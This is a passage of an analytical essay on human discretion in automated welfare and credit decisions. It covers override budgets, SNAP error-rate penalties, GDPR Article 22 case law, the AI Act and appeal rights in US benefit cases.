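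Caseworkers exercise discretion mainly in deciding what to enter into ALLEGRO. A claimant's home does not count as an asset if it is of "appropriate" size and value, and a partner's income counts only if the two depend on each other. Caseworkers have to settle such questions before ALLEGRO can calculate anything. German law supports this division of work through the principle of individual case justice, which requires officials to establish each person's circumstances. Claimants can also go to the job centre and dispute the figure with a person.

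Staff with broad discretion were not always generous. Claimants told the researchers that documents went missing and that staff pressed them not to apply for support they were entitled to. Caseworkers, not software, decided whether to impose sanctions, which could remove the entire benefit. ALLEGRO therefore kept the advantages of human decisions, but also the risk that a claimant would get an unhelpful caseworker.

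The study is exploratory. It draws on documents and six interviews from 2019, and the agency refused access to its developers. About a third of municipalities used other software. The agency was moving towards more automation, starting with renewals for people whose circumstances had not changed. These renewals are a sensible place to start because they leave nothing for a caseworker to judge.

### When overrides are limited

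A caseworker who can override only two recommendations a day must decide whether to use an override on the first wrong recommendation of the morning, since doing so may leave none for a worse case in the afternoon. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with an agent who handles T cases in turn and may override the default at most K times.

In each period of the model, two households arrive and one place is available. The default gives it to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the gain from overriding is the difference between the two benefits. The agent sees the gain in the current case but not in later ones. The best policy is to override when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override. That value is the total gain the agent can expect from the remaining cases with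 the override still available, minus the total expected without it.

In the simplest interesting case, an agent has one override to use over two periods. Suppose half of all cases offer no gain from an override, and the gains in the other half follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4, so small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare. In the second period, the agent has no reason to save the override and will use it for any gain. Keeping it until then is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average, so the threshold for using it in the first period is a gain of 2.

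For an exponential distribution with a mean of 4, the chance that a gain exceeds 2 is e^(−2/4), or about 61 per cent. Only half of cases offer any gain, so the agent overrides in the first period about 30 per cent of the time. The average total gain under this rule is 3.2, compared with 3.0 for an agent who uses the override in the first case that offers any gain, however small.

Applying the same calculation to three periods shows how the threshold moves.

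| Periods left | Overrides left | Threshold | Chance of overriding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 41% |

The unit of measurement makes no difference. If the gains are in weeks of stable housing and someone converts them to days, the average becomes 28 and the threshold 14, but the chance of overriding is still 30 per cent. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, and for a wide class of distributions. The shape of the distribution does matter. When very large gains are rare but possible, waiting is worthwhile, and the chance of overriding in the first of two periods falls to 20 per cent in one example and to less than 1 per cent in the most extreme one. When gains are all fairly similar, that chance is about a third.

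Under this threshold, an agent with two periods left does not override the default for a household that would gain 1.5, even though the agent knows the default is wrong by the agent's own standard. This is defensible for scarce housing, because the place goes to another household in need. It is much harder to defend for a benefit that the claimant is entitled to, so an agency should not count corrections of wrong benefit decisions against any quota. Few agencies are likely to set such a quota openly, but a daily target or a supervisor's limited patience can have the same effect.

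The model also assumes that the agent can measure the gain exactly, which is optimistic because human overrides often turn out to be mistakes. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a threshold would still be best if the agent had only a rough estimate, but they leave the details for later work.

### Homelessness placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues examined records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014 to see whether real caseworkers behave like the agent in the model. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter, the usual option, or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. They relied on professional judgement and had no scoring tool to override, so the researchers inferred a default by fitting a short decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's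 prediction.

Caseworkers' overrides varied with the supply of places. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker moved a household down from transitional housing to shelter were 19 per cent lower. The odds of moving a household up were 10 per cent higher, though that estimate is less certain. Extra departures from emergency shelter had the opposite effects. In the model, a free place has the same effect as a larger budget and lowers the threshold.

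Caseworkers also used more discretion at the start of the week and of the financial year. The odds of an override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, enough to raise an override rate of 20 per cent to about 24 per cent. The odds were highest in October, when the federal financial year begins, and 41 per cent lower in December. The model predicts this early use of discretion when gains are fairly similar.

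Pokharel and colleagues are careful about these results. Nobody observed the gains, and the finding about free places fits any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity. The calendar pattern may come from staffing and intake. Households that wait over the weekend may also be worse off by Monday, so Monday's cases could call for more departures even without rationing. The inferred default is another weakness, because a caseworker who departed from the tree's prediction may not have felt bound by any rule.

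Even so, the link with free places suggests that override rates are an unreliable measure of how staff regard the software, since the rate can fall because the housing is full.

### What the SNAP error rate leaves out

Targets can influence judgement as strongly as capacity does. American states are now under pressure over payment errors in SNAP, the food assistance programme. The federal government has so far paid the full cost of the benefits, but from October 2027 most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of it, depending on their rate. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, puts the national error rate for 2025 at 10.62 per cent and reports that 35 states would have to contribute at their current error rates. Nine states have rates low enough to guarantee an initial exemption, according to Lieb (2026), in *Dozens of states could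 face new costs because of high error rates*.

The amount a state owes steps up at error rates of 6, 8 and 10 per cent, so a small change in the rate can make a large difference. A state that distributes $2 billion a year would owe $300 million at an error rate of 10.1 per cent and $200 million at 9.9 per cent, so correcting $4 million of mistakes would save it $100 million. However, Congress allowed states with particularly high error rates a delay of up to two years. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticises this as unfair to states that pay more accurately.

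The rate counts money paid above or below the correct amount, mostly because of honest mistakes by staff or claimants. It does not count eligible people whom the state wrongly refuses. States measure those refusals separately, and the new bill does not depend on them.

In an invented example, a state pays 1,000 households $300 a month each in food benefits. Nine hundred have simple circumstances and an error rate of 4 per cent. The other 100 have irregular wages or shared custody of children, and an error rate of 40 per cent. The overall rate is 7.6 per cent, so the state owes 5 per cent of the benefits, or $180,000 a year. Caseworkers then start asking the complicated households for more documents, and 50 that are entitled to help give up or are refused. The error rate falls to 5.9 per cent and the state owes nothing, but the 50 households lose $180,000 a year in benefits. If the rate counted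 those households as errors, it would have risen to 10.6 per cent.

Asking for another payslip is a reasonable response to a doubtful file, and it will never cause a payment error. But the families with the least regular lives, who are most likely to need someone's judgement, then take the most work to approve, even if no caseworker intends this.

There is still a good case for penalising payment errors. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that the debate has overlooked the low-income households these errors affect most. An underpaid family has less to eat, and an overpaid one may later have to repay money it has already spent. A state with no reason to care about errors would probably tolerate more of both. The scheme's weakness is that it does not count wrongful refusals, which Congress could add while keeping the penalty.

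States are buying software to bring their rates down. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a claim. Blake reports that it reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that scores possible errors by risk, and says the system has caused no wrongful refusals or delays. Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning.

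The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that its tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language (Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026)). These applicants could easily be among the 100 complicated households in the example. A flag takes up their time even if the caseworker dismisses it.

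Staff also have less capacity to investigate flags properly. Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions* notes that the law that introduced the penalties also reduced the federal contribution to administrative costs. The law also added work requirements that staff have to check. Enrolment had fallen sharply by August 2026, which Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) links to the new work rules, stricter checks and backlogs. The size of the fall does not show how many of the people who lost their benefits still qualified.

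*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) offers a general explanation for why agencies drift towards control rather than support. Officials can count recovered money within a budget year, but they can't easily count the crises that timely payments prevented. Political pressure therefore favours control, and reversing the drift is expensive.

Dedyaev's clearest example is also from Michigan. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud, which replaced about 400 employees who had reviewed claims. It could cut off people who did not answer a letter within ten days, and it wrongly accused about 40,000 people in two years. A single administrative decision started this, but undoing the damage took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev argues that what matters most in any such system is who bears the cost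 of a false alarm. If payments continue while a caseworker looks into a flag, the agency bears it and has a reason to buy accurate software.

### Who takes the blame

Michigan's health department says of its new tool, "The eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." This reassures claimants that a person decides, but it also tells specialists that they will answer for mistakes the software helped cause.

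Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who is blamed for a failure they may have had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of their systems. A caseworker who signs off 12 decisions a day but has time to question only two is in a similar position.

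The risk of blame can also lead staff to follow the software's recommendations, as Albright's study of bail judges suggested. If caseworkers are criticised five times as much for wrongly departing from a recommendation as for wrongly following one, following it is safer for them unless they are more than 83 per cent sure it is wrong.

Even without a recommendation, a prediction can give supervisors a standard to judge staff by. Arni and Körtner (*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, 2026) analyse an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be out of work, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their cases. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

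Caseworkers who saw a prediction of short unemployment were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and these job seekers, who already had good prospects, left unemployment faster. Arni and Körtner's explanation is that a long spell of unemployment is easy to excuse when nobody knows how difficult the case was, but once the record contains a prediction of three months, a client still looking for work after six makes the caseworker look bad.

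When caseworkers had no prediction, they did not put more effort into the people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This suggests that they do not simply prefer clients who are likely to succeed, and it supports the explanation based on blame. However, the researchers inferred that explanation from behaviour and did not measure fear of criticism directly. Supervisors in Fribourg could have changed the incentive by asking first about the clients predicted to take longest to find work.

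An agency can protect caseworkers who depart from the software's recommendation and still hold them accountable. It can judge each departure by what the caseworker knew and wrote down at the time, and bear the risk itself when a well-reasoned decision turns out badly. It can review a sample of accepted recommendations in the same way, so that caseworkers also need a reason to agree with the software.

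### Treating like cases alike

Staff with the authority, time and protection to use their judgement will sometimes reach different answers in similar cases. For example, two parents each fall €200 short on their childcare contribution after a month in hospital. The first parent's official counts this as hardship, but the second parent's official does not. The second parent has a fair complaint even if each decision was defensible on its own.

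Such worries were one reason Poland introduced its algorithm. Under the earlier system, staff decided which unemployed people needed help most, and critics objected that treatment varied from place to place and that better-skilled people got preference (*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*). In *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022) accept that automation can make services more consistent, but argue that agencies must trade this off against responding to people's particular circumstances.

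People whose circumstances are similar in the ways that matter should get similar answers, so someone has to say which circumstances matter. Consistency alone is not enough, since the Dutch courts treated parents alike for years by ordering all of them to repay everything.

Recording reasons is the easiest way to begin. "Hardship" is too vague to help the next official, but "in hospital for five weeks, paid the missing €200 on discharge" identifies the facts that made the difference. A supervisor can then search for other parents who were in hospital and see whether they got the same answer. Recording reasons takes extra minutes of typing, and it may also discourage staff from using discretion. Considine and colleagues point out that caseworkers who know that administrators can open their records at any time tend to keep closer to the rules. An agency that uses the reasons mainly to find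 fault will soon have fewer departures from the rules to learn from.

Shared precedents make use of those reasons. The agency publishes short, anonymous summaries of decided cases to its staff, and an official with a similar case either follows the earlier decision or explains what is different. This keeps some flexibility, since officials don't have to apply a precedent about a hospital stay to a case about a stolen bank card. But a bad precedent can spread as widely as a programmer's mistake, and the Dutch court took years to abandon its own bad precedent. Someone senior needs the power to withdraw bad precedents and the duty to reopen the cases that relied on them.

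The third method is to have a second person read the file. Suppose 80 per cent of an agency's officials would accept the hospital stay as hardship. If one official decides each case, two parents in identical circumstances have a 32 per cent chance of getting different answers. If a second official reads every file, and a third decides when the first two disagree, that chance falls to about 19 per cent. The agency pays for an average of 2.3 readings per case instead of one.

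Where officials are evenly split, however, adding readers does not make decisions more consistent. Two parents with identical cases have a 50 per cent chance of getting different answers whether one official or three read each case, because the majority depends on who is on duty. A senior official has to settle such a case and make the answer a precedent. Second readers can still help to find these cases, provided they decide without seeing the first reader's conclusion.

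The agency also has to choose which files get a second reading. Checking only the decisions that depart from the software's result would save money, but departing would then take officials longer and expose them to more scrutiny than accepting, which would bring back the pressure to agree. A random sample of both kinds of decision would cost less than reading everything twice. It would also cover cases like that of the parent whose official accepted the software's demand for full repayment without asking why €200 was missing.

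## Legal rights to human involvement, reasons and appeal

When an official accepts a computer-generated demand for repayment without opening the file, the letter carries the official's name, but it is unclear whether a person made the decision. Some legal protections apply only to decisions made without a person. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018.

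### Article 22 and the Schufa judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

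Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated unless a human reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers the relevant data. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rules on such decisions by having someone click "approve" on every screen.

It is harder to say who has decided when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), came from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) and concerned Schufa, the German credit reference agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after Schufa supplied negative information about her. She asked Schufa for her data and asked it to remove entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said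 that its customers made the actual decisions.

On that view, OQ could not get an explanation from either company, because Schufa, which could explain the score, had not made a decision, and the lender that had made one did not have the explanation. The court solved this by treating the score itself as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so companies must comply even if nobody complains.

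Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. But if a bank refuses 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, its loan officers may be copying the score, or they may be reading each file and agreeing with the score because most of these applicants are bad risks. Files with evidence against the score help distinguish the two. If ten of the 100 files contain proof that a listed debt belongs to somebody else, and the officers still refuse seven of those ten applicants, the score probably determines the decision.

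The same reasoning could apply to benefits. A fraud flag that only sends a claim to a caseworker probably falls outside Article 22, but one that also stops the payment may fall within it, since a family can miss its rent while it waits. Breaking the rule can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

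### A revision that is not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. The dispute is mainly about the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. If a loan officer could have decided the plumber's application, it is hard to argue that automation was necessary. A bank that accepts this needs either the plumber's consent or a law that authorises the software.

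The proposal could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. National governments removed the change from their first draft. The Council of the EU (2026), where those governments negotiate, restored part of it in a later draft of 21 May. The restored part is in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read a law. Under this recital, a company could automate a decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

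The governments agreed on their common position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once it has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the two sides agree, the original Article 22 applies.

Some borrowers have a newer right that doesn't depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for an explanation, respond to it and request a review. The directive requires national rules to apply from 20 November 2026. It protects only consumers, so it would not help a plumber borrowing to buy a van for the business.

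### The British test and the AI Act

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. The Act does not specify how much time or power a reviewer needs.

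The Act also permits more automation than EU law does. In most cases an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank can therefore automate more refusals, but each refused applicant can ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

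Benefit claimants may struggle to find out whether the test applies to them. The barristers' magazine Counsel reports that the Department for Work and Pensions had deployed 58 automations by March 2025, 38 of them active, and that together they had handled 44.46 million claims. A register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, listed nine automated tools used in welfare administration and rated six of them low on transparency. One tool scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit and sends those above a threshold to staff. The law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998, but Counsel argues that the law presumes a human is responsible for the computer.

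Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies before anyone has made a decision. Developers of "high-risk" systems must build them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include scoring people's creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for public benefits.

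The developers' duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the governments and the Parliament agreed to postpone them for these uses to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, banks and benefits agencies do not have to comply yet.

| | GDPR Article 22 | British test | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The organisation that decides, including an agency whose score settles the matter | The organisation that decides | The developer, while the user supplies suitable staff |
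| What the human must do | Review the case with real power to change the result | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| What the affected person can demand | Human intervention, a chance to comment, a way to contest | The same, and information about the decision | Nothing under Article 14 itself, though Article 86 adds a right to an explanation |
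| When it applies | Since May 2018, with a revision under negotiation | Since 5 February 2026 | From 2 December 2027, after the postponement |

The German banks described earlier show the easy cases. An analyst who spends half a day on a yellow-light application has decided it under any of these tests, while a front-desk employee who only relays a red light has not.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that staff be able to override the system, but they may not do so, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that warning them about automation bias may change little. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Dutch child benefit, even though no official looks at most of the claims.

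### Three kinds of reason for one refused loan

American credit law largely does not distinguish between human and automated decisions. A lender that refuses credit must send an "adverse-action notice" within 30 days of receiving a complete application, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. The notice either gives the main reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and describe factors the lender actually used. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report, so the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

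The official commentary on these rules suggests that a lender can find the main reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, then listing the largest shortfalls. Suppose the bank had scored the self-employed plumber on a points system with a pass mark of 600.

| Factor | Plumber | Applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
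| Unpaid debts on the credit file | 5 | 50 | −45 |
| Income over the past three months | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| All other factors | 540 | 500 | +40 |
| Total | 575 | 600 | −25 |

The bank could write, "You scored 575 and needed 600." That reason is true, but the plumber can't act on it. Sending the whole formula as well would not help most applicants.

A useful reason would be, "You would have passed with an income of €2,500 a month over the past three months, instead of €2,000." The plumber's wrist has healed, so it makes sense to work for three months and apply again. But the income figure is correct, so the plumber has no error to point out.

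The plumber could contest a reason such as "Your credit file shows an unpaid phone bill of €340 from March 2025." If the bill belongs to someone else with the same name, the plumber can prove it. Without the false entry, the plumber would get 50 points for that factor instead of 5, which would bring the total to 620, and the bank would approve the loan.

An American lender would have to mention both the debt and the income, but would not have to explain how each counted. The applicant would therefore not learn that €2,500 was enough, and might have to get the details of the debt from the credit agency.

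Lenders worry that detailed reasons help applicants manipulate their scores. An applicant who knows the income threshold could borrow from a friend and report the money as earnings. This is a fair objection to publishing every threshold, but it hardly applies to telling applicants about a debt recorded in error, because removing the error makes the score more accurate.

The plumber might also accept every fact but object to the rule, arguing that three months' income is a poor guide to someone who has just had a broken wrist. A bank can keep a crude rule if it is lawful. A benefits agency has less freedom, because a claimant can argue that the rule in the software differs from the one in the statute.

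### Explaining the logic of a credit score

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The CJEU settled what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator refused CK the contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed rated her a very good risk. The Vienna court pointed out that this contradicted the refusal.

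The court's expert thought CK needed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same method over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the answer.

The EU court instead held that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. A complex formula or an account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, much like the plumber's €2,500. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

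Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The judgment helps applicants whose data contain an error more than those whose lender uses a faulty model. Suppose the bank had meant to require €1,500 a month, but a programmer typed €2,500. Telling an applicant that €2,500 would have been enough would be accurate, concise and intelligible, but it would not reveal the mistake. Only someone who can compare the software with the bank's policy could find it. Applicants therefore need a short explanation, and the authority that handles complaints needs the full details.

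An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to enforce the ruling, and few people would persist that long over a €10 contract.

### Appeal as a way of correcting errors

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the person learns of the decision and the reason for it, sees the data behind it, reaches a reviewer who can change the result, and can get by until the appeal is decided. The agency then has to find the other people affected by the same fault. American benefit cases show what happens when each step fails.

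The legal starting point is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients adequate notice and a hearing before it stops their benefits. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, reviews lawsuits that apply this principle to software. Most concern Medicaid programmes that use a formula to set a disabled person's hours or budget for care at home.

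**Notice.** Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer used, and it could treat a lack of reply as evidence of fraud. It also spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with yearly wages. Brown and colleagues cite about 48,000 fraud accusations, five times as many as under the previous system, and a state review that found 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong.

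In 2011 and 2012, people in Idaho started calling lawyers because the state had cut their care budgets and they did not know why. The yearly budget of Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 in 2012.

Judges disagree about what a notice must contain. The Idaho court told the state to list the scores behind each cut and what the assessor had observed, but did not require it to mention the software. An Arkansas court wanted the notice to mention the algorithm too, and the particular answers that had led to the cut. The Arkansas version is better for claimants, because someone who does not know that a formula set their hours is unlikely to ask whether the formula is wrong.

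**Access to the data.** Idaho's formula was in a spreadsheet that the state refused to share. Evidence in a lawsuit that came to include more than 4,000 people with developmental disabilities showed that the state had built the formula from 733 of 3,512 records, because the rest were incomplete or unreliable. Assessors copied figures by hand from about 17 pages, and the state had not updated the costs each year as it knew it should. No single claimant could have discovered these flaws from a letter about one budget. The court held that the results were so arbitrary that they violated the constitution.

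West Virginia also kept its factors and weights secret, and a judge there found that people could not "meaningfully challenge" the result. In Europe, the right of access to data may narrow. The May draft by the Council of the EU would let an organisation refuse a request if it can show that the requester's intention is abusive, such as provoking a refusal to claim compensation. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or made to check whether the organisation acted lawfully. Claimants preparing an appeal often have to make broad requests because they do not yet know where the mistake is.

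A reviewer needs the power to change a decision. Idaho's programme managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and the phrase was undefined. In Oregon, disabled people argued in court that a hidden formula fixed their hours and that assessors could not change them. If they were right, appealing to an assessor could not have changed their hours.

Claimants may need help as well as a reviewer. The Idaho judge noted that people with developmental disabilities faced a complex process without explanations, written standards or, in many cases, anyone to help them. The state had to make sure each of them had a suitable representative, at public expense.

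Michigan's fraud findings give a rough measure of how much human involvement reduced errors. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the state had re-examined 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone and found 85 per cent of them wrong. Among another 22,589 findings in which staff had some part, the error rate was lower but still 44 per cent. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so their judgement may not account for the whole difference.

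**Payment during an appeal.** Bradley Ledgerwood of Arkansas, who needs help with eating and dressing, received 56 hours of paid care a week based on a nurse's assessment. A new algorithm cut this to 32 hours, although his condition had not changed. Over a six-month appeal, the difference would add up to 624 hours. His parents provided the care, and the family began to consider a nursing home.

Under *Goldberg*, benefits should continue until the hearing. If 100 people receiving $500 a month appeal and wait four months for a hearing, the state pays them $200,000. If 60 of them lose, the state may never recover the $120,000 it paid them. If it stops payments instead, the 40 who win each go without $2,000 while they wait, and some will have lost their homes by then. Michigan went further and took money from the wages and tax refunds of people it had accused, with penalties of up to four times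 the disputed benefits.

**Repair in other cases.** A successful appeal usually changes one person's result. The Idaho lawsuit affected more people because it was a class action, which covers everyone in the same position. The Arkansas case protected thousands of people's benefits, but on narrower grounds. The court stopped the state from using its algorithm because the state had not told the public that its new rule would replace nurses' judgement with the tool. The court did not decide whether 32 hours of care were enough for Ledgerwood. Four days later the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the tool, and the court blocked that too. Five months after that, the state started the ordinary procedure to bring back an amended version.

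### Technological due process

The Arkansas dispute fits an argument that the American legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron made nearly a decade earlier in *Technological Due Process*. The public can comment on a general rule before an American agency adopts it, and a person gets notice and a hearing when an agency applies a rule to them. Citron argues that software makes rules and applies them at once, without either protection. A programmer who changes a rule while coding it has made policy without public comment, and the people it affects may get a letter that does not mention the change.

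Citron thinks hearings do not solve this, partly because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert could show that it is wrong, but American courts decide whether due process requires such extra protection by weighing what the person stands to lose and how far the protection would reduce mistakes against what it would cost the government.

Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to examine the code, and the same fault affects 400 claimants who each stand to gain $3,000. The examination is worth $1.2 million to them together, 20 times what it costs. But a court that hears one claim at a time compares the full $60,000 with a single claimant's $3,000, so it may refuse the examination every time.

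Citron proposes "technological due process", which would adapt the old protections to software and replace some of them. Systems would keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. The automated benefit systems in Colorado and Texas had no such trail. Hearing officers would have to explain why they relied on a computer's result. Officials would also investigate the software themselves, so that claimants would not each have to prove it wrong. Citron calls this an "inquisitorial" model, after legal systems in which the judge leads the inquiry.

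The investigators in the last proposal need some independence, because an agency that bought a system to save money has reasons not to look hard for its mistakes. Citron presents quality control as only a partial substitute for hearings, which seems right, because an investigator can find a fault in the code but would not learn that a particular claimant had been in hospital.

Automation can also make an agency's policy worse by discouraging more flexible rules, and claimants cannot appeal against the absence of a rule. Citron reports that technology staff in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

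### Why appeals miss most mistakes

The right of appeal, which governments and companies often cite as the remedy for mistakes by software, helps only people who use it, and usually few do. Some of the best data come from health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which privately insure older and disabled Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. By KFF's count, patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those.

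People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong. But about 2.8 million refusals were not appealed. If even 11 per cent of those were wrong, more wrong refusals went unchallenged than were corrected on appeal.

People who appeal are also more likely than those who do not to have an adviser, free time, good English and a large sum at stake. Suppose software wrongly rejects claims from 500 people with an adviser and 500 without. If 30 per cent of the first group appeal and 3 per cent of the second, the agency receives 150 appeals from people with advisers and 15 from the others. A manager who studied only the appeals would conclude that the fault mostly affects people with advisers, when it affects both groups equally.

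Small losses are even easier to miss. A fault that takes €50 from each of 100,000 households costs them €5 million in total, but hardly anyone will spend a day at a tribunal over €50. Managers can then mistake the lack of appeals for satisfaction. Citron notes that poor notices also discourage people from asking for a hearing.

Appeals are still necessary because they bring in facts that no internal check would find, such as the severance payment missing from the German bank's data. An appeal is also a claimant's only chance to tell someone with authority that the rule itself is wrong.

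### Correcting mistakes without waiting for an appeal

An agency can also look for mistakes itself. If three appeals reveal that a program treats an empty medical record as proof that the applicant is healthy, the agency can list everyone it refused with an empty record and reopen their cases, whether or not they appealed. Reviewing 3,000 such cases at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

The main objection to human review is its cost. Reopening all 48,000 of Michigan's fraud accusations for an hour each, with staff costing $50 an hour, would have cost $2.4 million, about an eighth of the $20 million settlement. But Michigan is an extreme case, because nearly all the accusations were false. If only 1 per cent had been false, the same review would have found 480 mistakes at a cost of $5,000 each, which could be more than the benefits at stake.

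An agency can estimate how many of its decisions are wrong by first reopening a random 500 cases, for $25,000. If 465 are wrong, it should reopen every case. If five are wrong, it should check whether they share a cause and, if so, look only for other cases with that cause. It should not count refunds as a cost of reopening cases, because it already owed that money.

A review can also reveal that a claimant was overpaid. If the agency demands the money back, people will dread any letter about a review, and some will refuse to cooperate. The agency could promise not to reclaim overpayments that were its own fault. Taxpayers would bear the loss, but the agency would not recover much of the money anyway, because most claimants will have spent it on rent and food.

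Banks have less reason to reconsider past refusals, since the law does not generally entitle anyone to a loan. When the credit agency deletes the false phone bill, the plumber's score rises, but the bank's refusal stands unless someone runs the application again. The bank could automatically rerun the applications it refused in the past six months and write to the people who now pass. This would cost very little, and the bank would gain some good customers, although by then the plumber may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

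## Testing the whole system before and after launch

Reopening refused claims corrects mistakes that have already cost people money. An agency can catch many of these mistakes before launch, but only if it tests how staff and claimants respond as well as how the software performs. Testing the model alone on a file of past cases is cheaper, but a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

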